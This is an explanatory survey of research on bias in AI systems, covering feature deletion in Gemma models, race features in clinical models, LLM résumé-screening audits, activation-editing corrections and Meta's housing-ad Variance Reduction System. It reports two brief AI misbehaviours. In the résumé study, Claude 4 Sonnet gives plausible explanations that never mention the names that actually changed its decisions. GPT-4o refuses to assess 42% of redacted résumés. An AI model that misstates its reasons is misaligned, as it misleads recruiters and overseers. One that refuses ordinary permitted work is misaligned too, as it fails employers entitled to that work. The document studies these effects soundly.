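A model that cannot represent gender or race at all would also lose some legitimate abilities, such as recognising which names are usually women's when it translates a text. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether deletion can remove a stereotype and leave recognition intact. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or occupations and told it to attach a gender or race to each. With 400 names, the right answer was known and the score was accuracy. With 41 occupations, any consistent answer is a stereotype, and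 the score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an equal split:

KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c))

P(c) is how often the model chose label c, and R(c) is the reference share, which is 50% for each gender. The published figures seem to use base-2 logarithms. With that base, an occupation scores 1 if the model always labels it female, 0.19 if the model labels it female three times in four, and 0 if the labels split evenly.

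The researchers chose up to 100 features per layer, either by attribution, which selects those with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, as SHIFT does, or by correlation, which selects those most active when a particular group is involved. No one reviewed the lists. The table shows the results of deleting the features they chose using the names.

| Features deleted | Names labelled correctly | Occupational stereotyping |
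|---|---|---|
| Gender: none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender: attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender: correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Race: none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race: attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race: correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race: on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |

Deleting the features on the attribution list reduced racial stereotyping by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two points. It reduced gender stereotyping by only 6%. Deleting just the features on both lists (last row) nearly doubled racial stereotyping, even though they are a subset of the attribution list. Features evidently interact, so a developer cannot predict the effect of deleting several from the effect of deleting each one. These figures are averages across occupations, and racial stereotyping fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

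Deletion backfired most clearly on education, where the model had to state the degree each occupation requires. Deleting the attribution features increased the divergence from official US employment data by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for nearly everything. Before the deletion it assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time, and afterwards it always assigned them a bachelor's. Deleting the correlated features reduced the divergence by 31% but made the answers for lawyers worse. The model had always assigned lawyers a doctoral degree, the category closest to the professional doctorate that American lawyers normally hold, but after this deletion it assigned them a bachelor's 29% of the time.

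Several findings suggest that the successes are fragile. When the prompt asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every race deletion made racial stereotyping worse. Deleting the attribution features for gender and occupation raised perplexity, a measure of how garbled the output is, by 70.5%. The features with the largest effects responded to dates, programming code and technical prose, and were not recognisably about race or gender. A reviewer searching for gender features, as in SHIFT, would probably have passed over them. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. Deleting such general features may also disrupt the model's answers, making them less consistent so that they look less stereotyped.

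The researchers also used Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 sentences that contradict a stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% after they deleted the features chosen by attribution. This is better evidence of a useful effect, because garbled output would not improve accuracy. But every other way of choosing features also raised accuracy by almost nine points or more, and the researchers did not test deleting random features, so the choice of features may have mattered little.

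### Race features in clinical language models

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied hospital records instead of lists of words. They searched two Gemma-2 models for autoencoder features that predict whether a discharge summary describes a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. On its own, the strongest feature had an AUC of 0.63 in one model and 0.72 in the other. These features were active on "African American" and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

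To test whether the feature affects decisions, the researchers artificially strengthened it and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason, so a doctor reading them would not have learned what had changed the answer.

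These figures probably overstate the effect of race in ordinary use. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. The feature also represents arrests and gunshot wounds, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly as well as through race. It is disturbing that the model stores these things together, but this also makes the feature a poor way to change race alone.

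Deleting the feature worked well on a simple task in which the researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. They compared deletion with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Share of invented patients who were Black | Before | With instruction | Feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
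| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The result was very different when the models assessed real notes. Ahsan and Wallace inserted "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and measured how much the odds of the model answering "yes" rather than "no" changed. For uterine fibroids, the odds of a "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for the Black version of the patient, a difference of 0.51 on a logarithmic scale. Deleting all nine race features they had identified in that model reduced this difference by only 0.05. The difference fell by 0.03 for gestational hypertension and did not change in the other three tests, two of which concerned pain medication. Deleting features in five layers at once did no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made "yes"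 more likely for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features when the task is simple, but mixed with clinical concepts when the model reasons about a full note. If so, deleting more features would start to remove medical knowledge, and a reviewer would again have to ask which clinical features are proxies for race. Researchers working on résumé screening avoid part of this problem by editing whole directions for race and gender.

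### Reading neurons directly

All the methods that use autoencoders share two drawbacks. Someone has to train the autoencoder, and nobody can inspect what ends up in its error term. Marks and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because they found single neurons unreadable, and they abandoned a neuron-based version of SHIFT for the same reason. Work published in 2026 suggests that neurons may be easier to read than they thought.

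*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returned to a grammar test from the SHIFT paper, in which a model must choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have". About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, while Marks and colleagues had needed around 1,500 to explain half of Pythia's performance. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have an understandable job and that researchers had misread the early evidence against this. Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). An Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of only what activates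 it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a model's behavior small groups of neurons can explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found small groups of neurons that account for many predictions, but left many other prompts unexplained.

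If neurons are readable, a developer could apply SHIFT to any open model without training an autoencoder, and no error term would leave part of the computation unexplained. The poor result for neurons in the SHIFT table does not rule this out, because Marks and colleagues counted every number in an activation as a neuron, including those that pass between layers. The 2026 studies concern only the hidden units inside a layer, which are more likely to have a distinct function.

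Even a neuron that adds one concept at a time can serve different purposes in different texts. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Setting such a neuron to zero everywhere would remove both uses. A neuron that helps identify women in one biography and nurses in another would pose the same problem, so a developer might have to delete it only in certain contexts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Nobody appears to have repeated the occupation experiment with these neurons.

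## Language models that screen résumés: editing race and gender directions

Employers now use general-purpose language models to decide which applicants to interview. Researchers test these models much as economists have long tested human recruiters, by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*.

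### An audit of fourteen models

Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 American entry-level job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. A model read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women. The table shows the gaps for seven of the models in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

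| Model | Release | Callback rate | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
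| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names. Its gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no clear racial gap. Two of the nine results would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

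Most of these gaps are small by the usual legal standard, the four-fifths rule. The largest racial gap, Llama-3.1-8B's, corresponds to an adverse impact ratio of about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku's gap between men and women corresponds to a ratio of about 0.79, just below the threshold, because a six-point gap lowers the ratio more when the model calls back only a quarter of candidates.

Names can affect a model's decisions even when the average racial gap is small. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, yet it called back just one of the two candidates in 2,803 pairs. It chose the white-sounding name in 1,382 of them and the Black-sounding name in 1,421. Because the model called back only 13% of candidates, these split decisions accounted for nearly half of its callbacks. Comparing pairs of white-sounding names would show how much of this was a reaction to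 race and how much to any change in the text.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. On this account, early models reproduced the bias in their training text, the next generation overcorrected, and the latest are moving towards neutrality. This is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not compare any model before and after post-training and tested only one model from 2023. Release date also does not fully explain the differences between models, since the two Llama models came out four months apart and had very different racial gaps.

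However, Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, admitted 62% of university applicants with white names and 50% of equally qualified applicants with Black names. They had looked for prompts that produced a racial difference, so the result shows that some later models still have the old bias, but not how common it is.

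### Bias that appears in realistic tests

The prompt in the fourteen-model audit included only the company's name, the job title, the location and the date. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such details matter greatly. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked eight models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

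In a simple version of the test, these instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps were below two points in the four open models. The researchers then added text from Meta's public careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all settings, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with some individual instructions. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

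Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was too lenient to reveal an existing bias. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in that test. A name that slightly raises a candidate's score changes the decision only if the candidate is near the cut-off, and a model that accepts almost everyone has few candidates there. Lenders that approve most applicants have small gaps between groups for the same reason. Leniency cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3 27B still accepted 83% of candidates in the realistic setting.

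The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. One candidate had about 20 years of experience in military and government computing. The model judged the candidate's skills transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but gave the same background as a reason for rejection when the name was Todd Baker. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

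To see whether inspecting a model's internal features could have revealed the risk of bias in advance, Karvonen and Marks examined features from sparse autoencoders while the models took the simple test. Models with more influential race and gender features tended to become more biased in the realistic test. But the researchers had too few models to be confident in this pattern, and they could not reliably predict which instructions would fail.

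Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, averaged a model's activations on sentences by self-described experts, subtracted the average for novices, and treated the difference as a direction representing expertise. Pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations toward expertise raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%, so the direction does influence decisions. When users mentioned their race or sex, the model's activations shifted along this direction, but the reading level of its answers barely changed. The paper is inconsistent about whether these shifts were statistically significant. The shifts also tended to shrink in two of the three models when users gave their occupation, as résumés always do.

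### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's correction, affine concept editing, adjusts the model by changing its activations while it runs. It requires no retraining.

1. Run the model on two sets of texts, one about white people and one about Black people, and average the activations for each set.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the direction u.
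3. Calculate how far each average lies along u, which is its projection, and take the midpoint of the two projections, b.
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, shift every activation v along u until its projection equals b:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The researchers do this at every token in every layer, and repeat it with a second direction for sex. They also divide each number in the difference by its standard deviation before scaling, a step the following example leaves out.

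Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the averages are (2, 1) for white people and (5, 5) for Black people. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The white average's projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and the Black average's is 7, so the midpoint is 4.5.

The model processes the same résumé under two names. With the Black-sounding name, the activation is (4, 7) and its projection is 8, which is 3.5 too high, so the edit subtracts 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, 2.8) from the activation.

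| | Original activation | Projection | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé with Black-sounding name | (4, 7) | 8 | (1.9, 4.2) |
| Same résumé with white-sounding name | (1, 3) | 3 | (1.9, 4.2) |

The two versions become identical, so the rest of the model processes them identically. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to u, which ideally includes the candidate's qualifications. If the name also affects the activation in directions other than u, some difference remains. For example, if the second activation had been (1, 2), the edit would have moved it to about (2.4, 3.8).

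Ordinary concept erasure sets the projection to zero instead of the midpoint. That would move both résumés to (−0.8, 0.6). A projection of zero is well below both groups' averages of 2 and 7, and the later layers may never have learned to process such an activation. This could be why the Gemma-3 models couldn't give valid answers after erasure but could after the midpoint edit.

As with the gender direction in the occupation classifiers, a race direction found from unbalanced texts in step 1 would also capture differences in qualifications. Karvonen and Marks used artificial decision scenarios that differ only in the person described, which should prevent this.

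### Remaining gaps and side effects

After the edit, gaps between groups were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. This held for both the Meta prompt and a selective one based on General Motors, although the researchers had used neither to find the directions.

The edit also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni network. With names removed, some models favoured candidates linked to historically Black institutions (Howard or Morehouse) over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. These colleges differ in more than race, but editing a direction that the researchers had derived from other texts about race removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

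The researchers measured the side effects of the edits with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They also recorded how many candidates each model accepted in a realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
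| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three models lost about one point or less on the exam, and Gemma-3 12B lost almost four. Acceptance rates changed more, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the removal of bias, but this is doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. Raising the acceptance rate for white candidates to the rate for Black candidates would increase the overall rate by half the gap, or six points for a gap of 12. The overall rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general.

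Mistral's acceptance rate fell by 6.8 points. If its racial gap was 11 points, as in the Meta test, lowering the Black candidates' acceptance rate to the white candidates' rate would account for 5.5 points of that fall. Much of the correction therefore seems to come from accepting fewer Black candidates rather than more white candidates. An employer with a fixed number of interviews could adjust the cut-off afterwards, but would need to measure the gap again.

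### A race subspace tied to one prompt

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B short invented profiles of university and job applicants with Asian, Black, Latino or white names. To measure bias, they calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions on the same qualifications and averaged it over all profiles, which gives a score from 0 to 50. Gemma scored 13.5 on admissions, which means that the name changed the outcome for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

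Instructions against bias did more harm than good. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring bias score from 8.6 to 20.3, where higher means more biased. Several firmer instructions made it reject every candidate, which produces a perfect bias score, so the score is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

Nguyen and Tan trained a search procedure to find the part of the activation that carries race, rather than averaging two groups. The procedure looked for a set of directions, or subspace, where copying one applicant's values to another would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. With the best subspace for Gemma, copying the values had the intended effect 85% of the time. Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races reduced the bias score by 58% on admissions and 38% on hiring, while the share of applicants accepted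 rose by five percentage points or less.

They then tested whether the subspace for admissions worked elsewhere. It reduced the bias score for hiring decisions by 63%. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit reduced Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. Results for Llama were weaker still.

Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred better. Nguyen and Tan's subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained much besides race. They also trained it on yes-or-no decisions in one format and applied it only at the last token of one layer. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction per attribute throughout the network, and their models were several times larger. Running both methods on the same model would show which of these differences matters, but nobody appears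 to have done this. Until someone does, an employer should retest an edited model whenever the prompt changes, and compare acceptance rates as well as the gaps between groups.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is a simpler kind of edit that adds a fixed vector to every activation to push the model towards a general tendency, such as avoiding stereotyped answers. It cannot make two résumés identical. In the example above, adding the same vector to (4, 7) and (1, 3) would leave them as far apart as before.

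*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with three alternatives on Mistral 7B, a model from 2023: an instruction to be fair; Self-Debias, which had the model check its own draft answers for bias; and fine-tuning, or further training, on the same examples that produced the steering vectors. The table averages the published scores over the types of bias in each test, and higher is better.

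| | No correction | Instruction | Self-Debias | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 52.1 | 61.1 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet | 70.6 | 67.3 | not applicable | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

BBQ contains questions such as which of two people was driving a speeding car. In half of them, the text does not contain the answer, and the correct response is that it cannot be determined. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to provoke stereotyped answers, and StereoSet measures the probability a model assigns to stereotyped sentences.

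Steering did best on the first two tests and reduced the model's general ability the least. Fine-tuning did best on StereoSet, but its MMLU score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. That suggests a failed training run more than an inherent weakness of fine-tuning. Oddly, a one-sentence instruction about fairness also lowered the score on this academic exam by 16 points. Siddique and colleagues scored the model's generated text, so the instruction may have made the model refuse questions or answer in an unexpected format.

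The comparison therefore supports steering as a low-compute option for a small model, but gives little evidence of how well a carefully fine-tuned model would do. None of the tests involved choosing between job applicants. The religion vector also lowered the StereoSet score from 87.6 to 83.5, so a developer would have to check each vector separately.

### Employers who cannot edit the model

All these edits require access to a model's weights. An employer that uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through an online service doesn't have this access and can change only what it sends to the model. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested two such measures on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. One of the measures,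 an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and sex, made no meaningful difference.

Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap. But GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder for the name triggered its safety filter. Redaction also leaves other clues, as the experiment with alumni networks showed. An employer could delete those too, but a college is often a legitimate part of a candidate's record.

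An edit also corrects bias only for attributes that its developer has thought of and can illustrate with contrasting examples. Karvonen and Marks edited one direction between Black and white and another between male and female. They did not test for bias by age, disability or pregnancy, or against other ethnic groups, and there is no reason to expect that editing these two directions would remove it.

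### Choosing the better candidate

A screener that picks interviewees at random treats every name equally but doesn't help the employer find qualified candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured validity, meaning whether a model responds to relevant qualifications and ignores everything else.

Real résumés rarely come with a correct ranking, so the researchers created résumés whose relative quality they knew. They had language models write a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 job advertisements. They then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding preferred ones. A model should choose the better candidate from such a pair, and decline to choose between two equally qualified candidates with different demographic details. The ranges below cover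 résumés written by two different models, and the last column is for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

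For most models, the errors in the first two columns were mainly refusals to choose, which a recruiter could resolve by reading both résumés. Llama 3.1 8B more often picked the worse candidate. These scores are probably optimistic, because the rate of correct choices fell by nine points on average on real résumés from an online forum.

Llama 3.3 70B had no clear racial gap in the fourteen-model audit, but it identified the better of two similar candidates at most half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did this best, but it picked some groups more often than others when the researchers forced it to choose between equally qualified candidates. White men tended to be the least likely to be chosen across the models, though GPT-5 chose groups at close to even rates. Castleman and colleagues suspect overcorrection in post-training, as do Gao and colleagues, but neither group tested this explanation.

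Karvonen and Marks did not run a test like this on their edited models. An academic exam and an acceptance rate can reveal serious damage, but not whether an edited model still rates the stronger of two applicants higher. The paired résumés would test this directly.

### Passing an audit on average

A screening tool can also pass an audit overall but fail it for particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this in records from pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. They do not involve résumés or language models, but they record what happened to real applicants.

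Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then tested each position separately, as American guidelines require. About 11% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

Averaging hides such cases because gaps in different jobs can cancel out. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs, and the tool recommends 50 white applicants each time. If it recommends 30 Black applicants for the first job and 70 for the second, the overall ratio of Black to white recommendations is 1, although the ratio for the first job is 0.6.

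The vendor aims to remove adverse impact from every model before release, and an earlier outside review of seven models confirmed that training included a limit on such impact. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why gaps still appeared. One possibility is distribution shift between the training data and actual applicants.

Castleman and colleagues found that the preference for Black and female candidates shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. Averages over thousands of job postings, like those in the fourteen-model audit, could hide similar differences. Employers often can't test each job on real applicants, because many positions attract few people and most of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race. Those that use language models can instead run paired résumés through the exact prompt they use for each job.

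## Housing advertisements: a fairness constraint imposed by settlement

If Facebook never shows someone an advertisement for a flat, neither that person nor the landlord finds out, whereas an employer can see which applicants a screening model rejected. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to limit how much the people who see a housing advertisement may differ from the people eligible to see it. Meta had to enforce this constraint while each advertisement was running, unlike lenders' penalised training objectives, which shape a model before anyone uses it.

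### From targeting to delivery

An advertiser chooses who may see an advertisement (targeting), and the platform then decides which of those people see it (delivery). Complaints about discrimination in Facebook's advertising date to 2016 (Claims Journal, 2022). In March 2019 Meta settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups, and by December it had removed targeting options related to race, sex and other protected attributes from housing advertisements.

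That did not resolve bias in delivery, the platform's selection of which users see an advertisement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and others with the first method for isolating the platform's role. The researcher runs two advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Competition from other advertisers affects both equally, so if one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the platform's choices must explain the difference. These tests, first published in 2019, found skews by sex and race, and later tests found them in advertisements for jobs and education. A 2022 test examined a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The tool's audiences were still biased after Meta had modified it to comply with the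 2019 settlement.

The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) traces the federal case to a 2018 complaint by the US housing department, which covered both ad targeting and ad delivery. According to ProPublica, the case was the first federal challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped offering its similar-audience tool for housing advertisements, and promised to build a system called the Variance Reduction System. The agreement left the numerical targets open and would have lapsed if the two sides had not settled on them, which they did in January 2023.

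### How the system shifts an audience

The system compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible share is its share of all the advertisements that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the previous 30 days, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones. Its delivered share is its share of the impressions of this advertisement, where an impression is one showing to one user. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

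V = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose Meta has shown an advertisement for a flat 1,000 times.

| | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 15% | 8% | 7 |
| Hispanic users | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| White users | 55% | 67% | 12 |
| Other users | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The differences add up to 24 percentage points, and the variance is half of that, 12%. Matching the eligible audience would require moving 120 of the 1,000 impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users.

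Meta cannot move impressions directly, because an auction decides which advertisement each user sees. Advertisements compete on

total value = bid × predicted chance of a click (or other action) + quality score

and the system multiplies the bid by a factor above or below 1. Suppose the bid is 10, the quality score is 0.02, and the best rival advertisement has a total value of 0.135 for both of the following users.

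| | Predicted chance of a click | Value before | Multiplier | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 1.0% | 0.120, loses | 1.2 | 0.140, wins |
| User B | 1.4% | 0.160, wins | 0.8 | 0.132, loses |

If A belongs to an under-reached group and B to an over-reached one, the variance falls. But the part of the system that chooses the multiplier never receives a user's race or sex. Imana and colleagues describe it as a machine-learning model that takes in the latest measured variance and a numerical summary of the user, and predicts whether raising or lowering the bid will shrink the gap. It must therefore rely on proxies in the summary, as reweighting did in Amsterdam.

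### Estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes

Most users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta does not record race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black American is twice as likely as a white one to live in a certain ZIP code. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black, so a person with that surname and ZIP code has a 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%, chance of being Black. Meta assigns a race when the probability passes 50%, so it would count all of 100 such users as Black, although about 43 of them are white.

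Mislabelling tends to hide a skew. If the method mislabels a fifth of each of two groups, whether or not they see the advertisement, it shrinks every measured difference by 40%. An advertisement with a true variance of 16% would have a measured variance of 9.6% and pass a 10% limit. Raising the threshold would make the labels more accurate but leave more people unlabelled. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, found that the results were sensitive to the threshold, but accepted a 50% threshold because it is common practice.

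Meta also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from the totals. The noise usually raises the measured variance, whereas mislabelling lowers it. If the delivered and eligible shares match exactly, noise in either direction makes them look different. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) describes artificial data in which the average variance was 5.0% without noise and 6.7% with it, and the share of advertisements within a 5% limit fell from 54.2% to 32.9%. For one advertisement, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) adds that noise can occasionally lower the measured variance, for example when many advertisements have few impressions.

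Imana and colleagues doubt that the noise is necessary, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate. They also write that Meta did not share the noise settings with the reviewer, but Guidehouse's 2024 report states that the agreement on targets defines those settings. Outsiders still cannot tell whether noise or mislabelling affects the published figures more.

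### The targets and the reviewer's figures

The targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is within 10% or 5%. They rose in three stages during 2023, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court. The table shows coverage by estimated race for advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

| Period | Within 10%: target | Within 10%: achieved | Within 5%: target | Within 5%: achieved |
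|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| May–August 2023 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 52.6% | 57.6% |
| September–December 2023 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| May–August 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Coverage was higher for sex than for race throughout. Guidehouse reported that in the period to August 2023, 93.5% of advertisements were already within the 10% limit for variance by sex, against a target of 84.8%. When the final targets took effect at the end of 2023, Guidehouse found that Meta had met the 10% target for race by only 1.2 points. That margin had grown by mid-2024, but 36% of advertisements still had a racial variance above 5%, and 16% had one above 10%.

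These figures are for advertisements with the system running, so they do not show how much it narrowed the gaps. Guidehouse checked Meta's coverage figures by recalculating them from totals that Meta supplied. The results matched to the decimal place, which confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations on artificial data. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent.

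### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran the first outside test of the system on real advertisements. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Meta's rules forbid undeclared housing advertisements, so they used six non-housing advertisements: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each version had a budget of $20 for 24 hours.

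Meta does not report the race of the people an advertisement reaches, but it does report the region of each impression. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to upload lists containing only Black voters from some media regions and only white voters from others. The region of each impression then indicated the viewer's race.

Without the system, the racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the other 18 pairs, leaving little to correct. The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected advertisements, which almost guarantees that those advertisements look close to the baseline. But their estimate of 42% Black and 58% white is very close to the 43% and 57% they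 found by checking how many voters on their lists Meta had matched to accounts, so the improvement is probably real.

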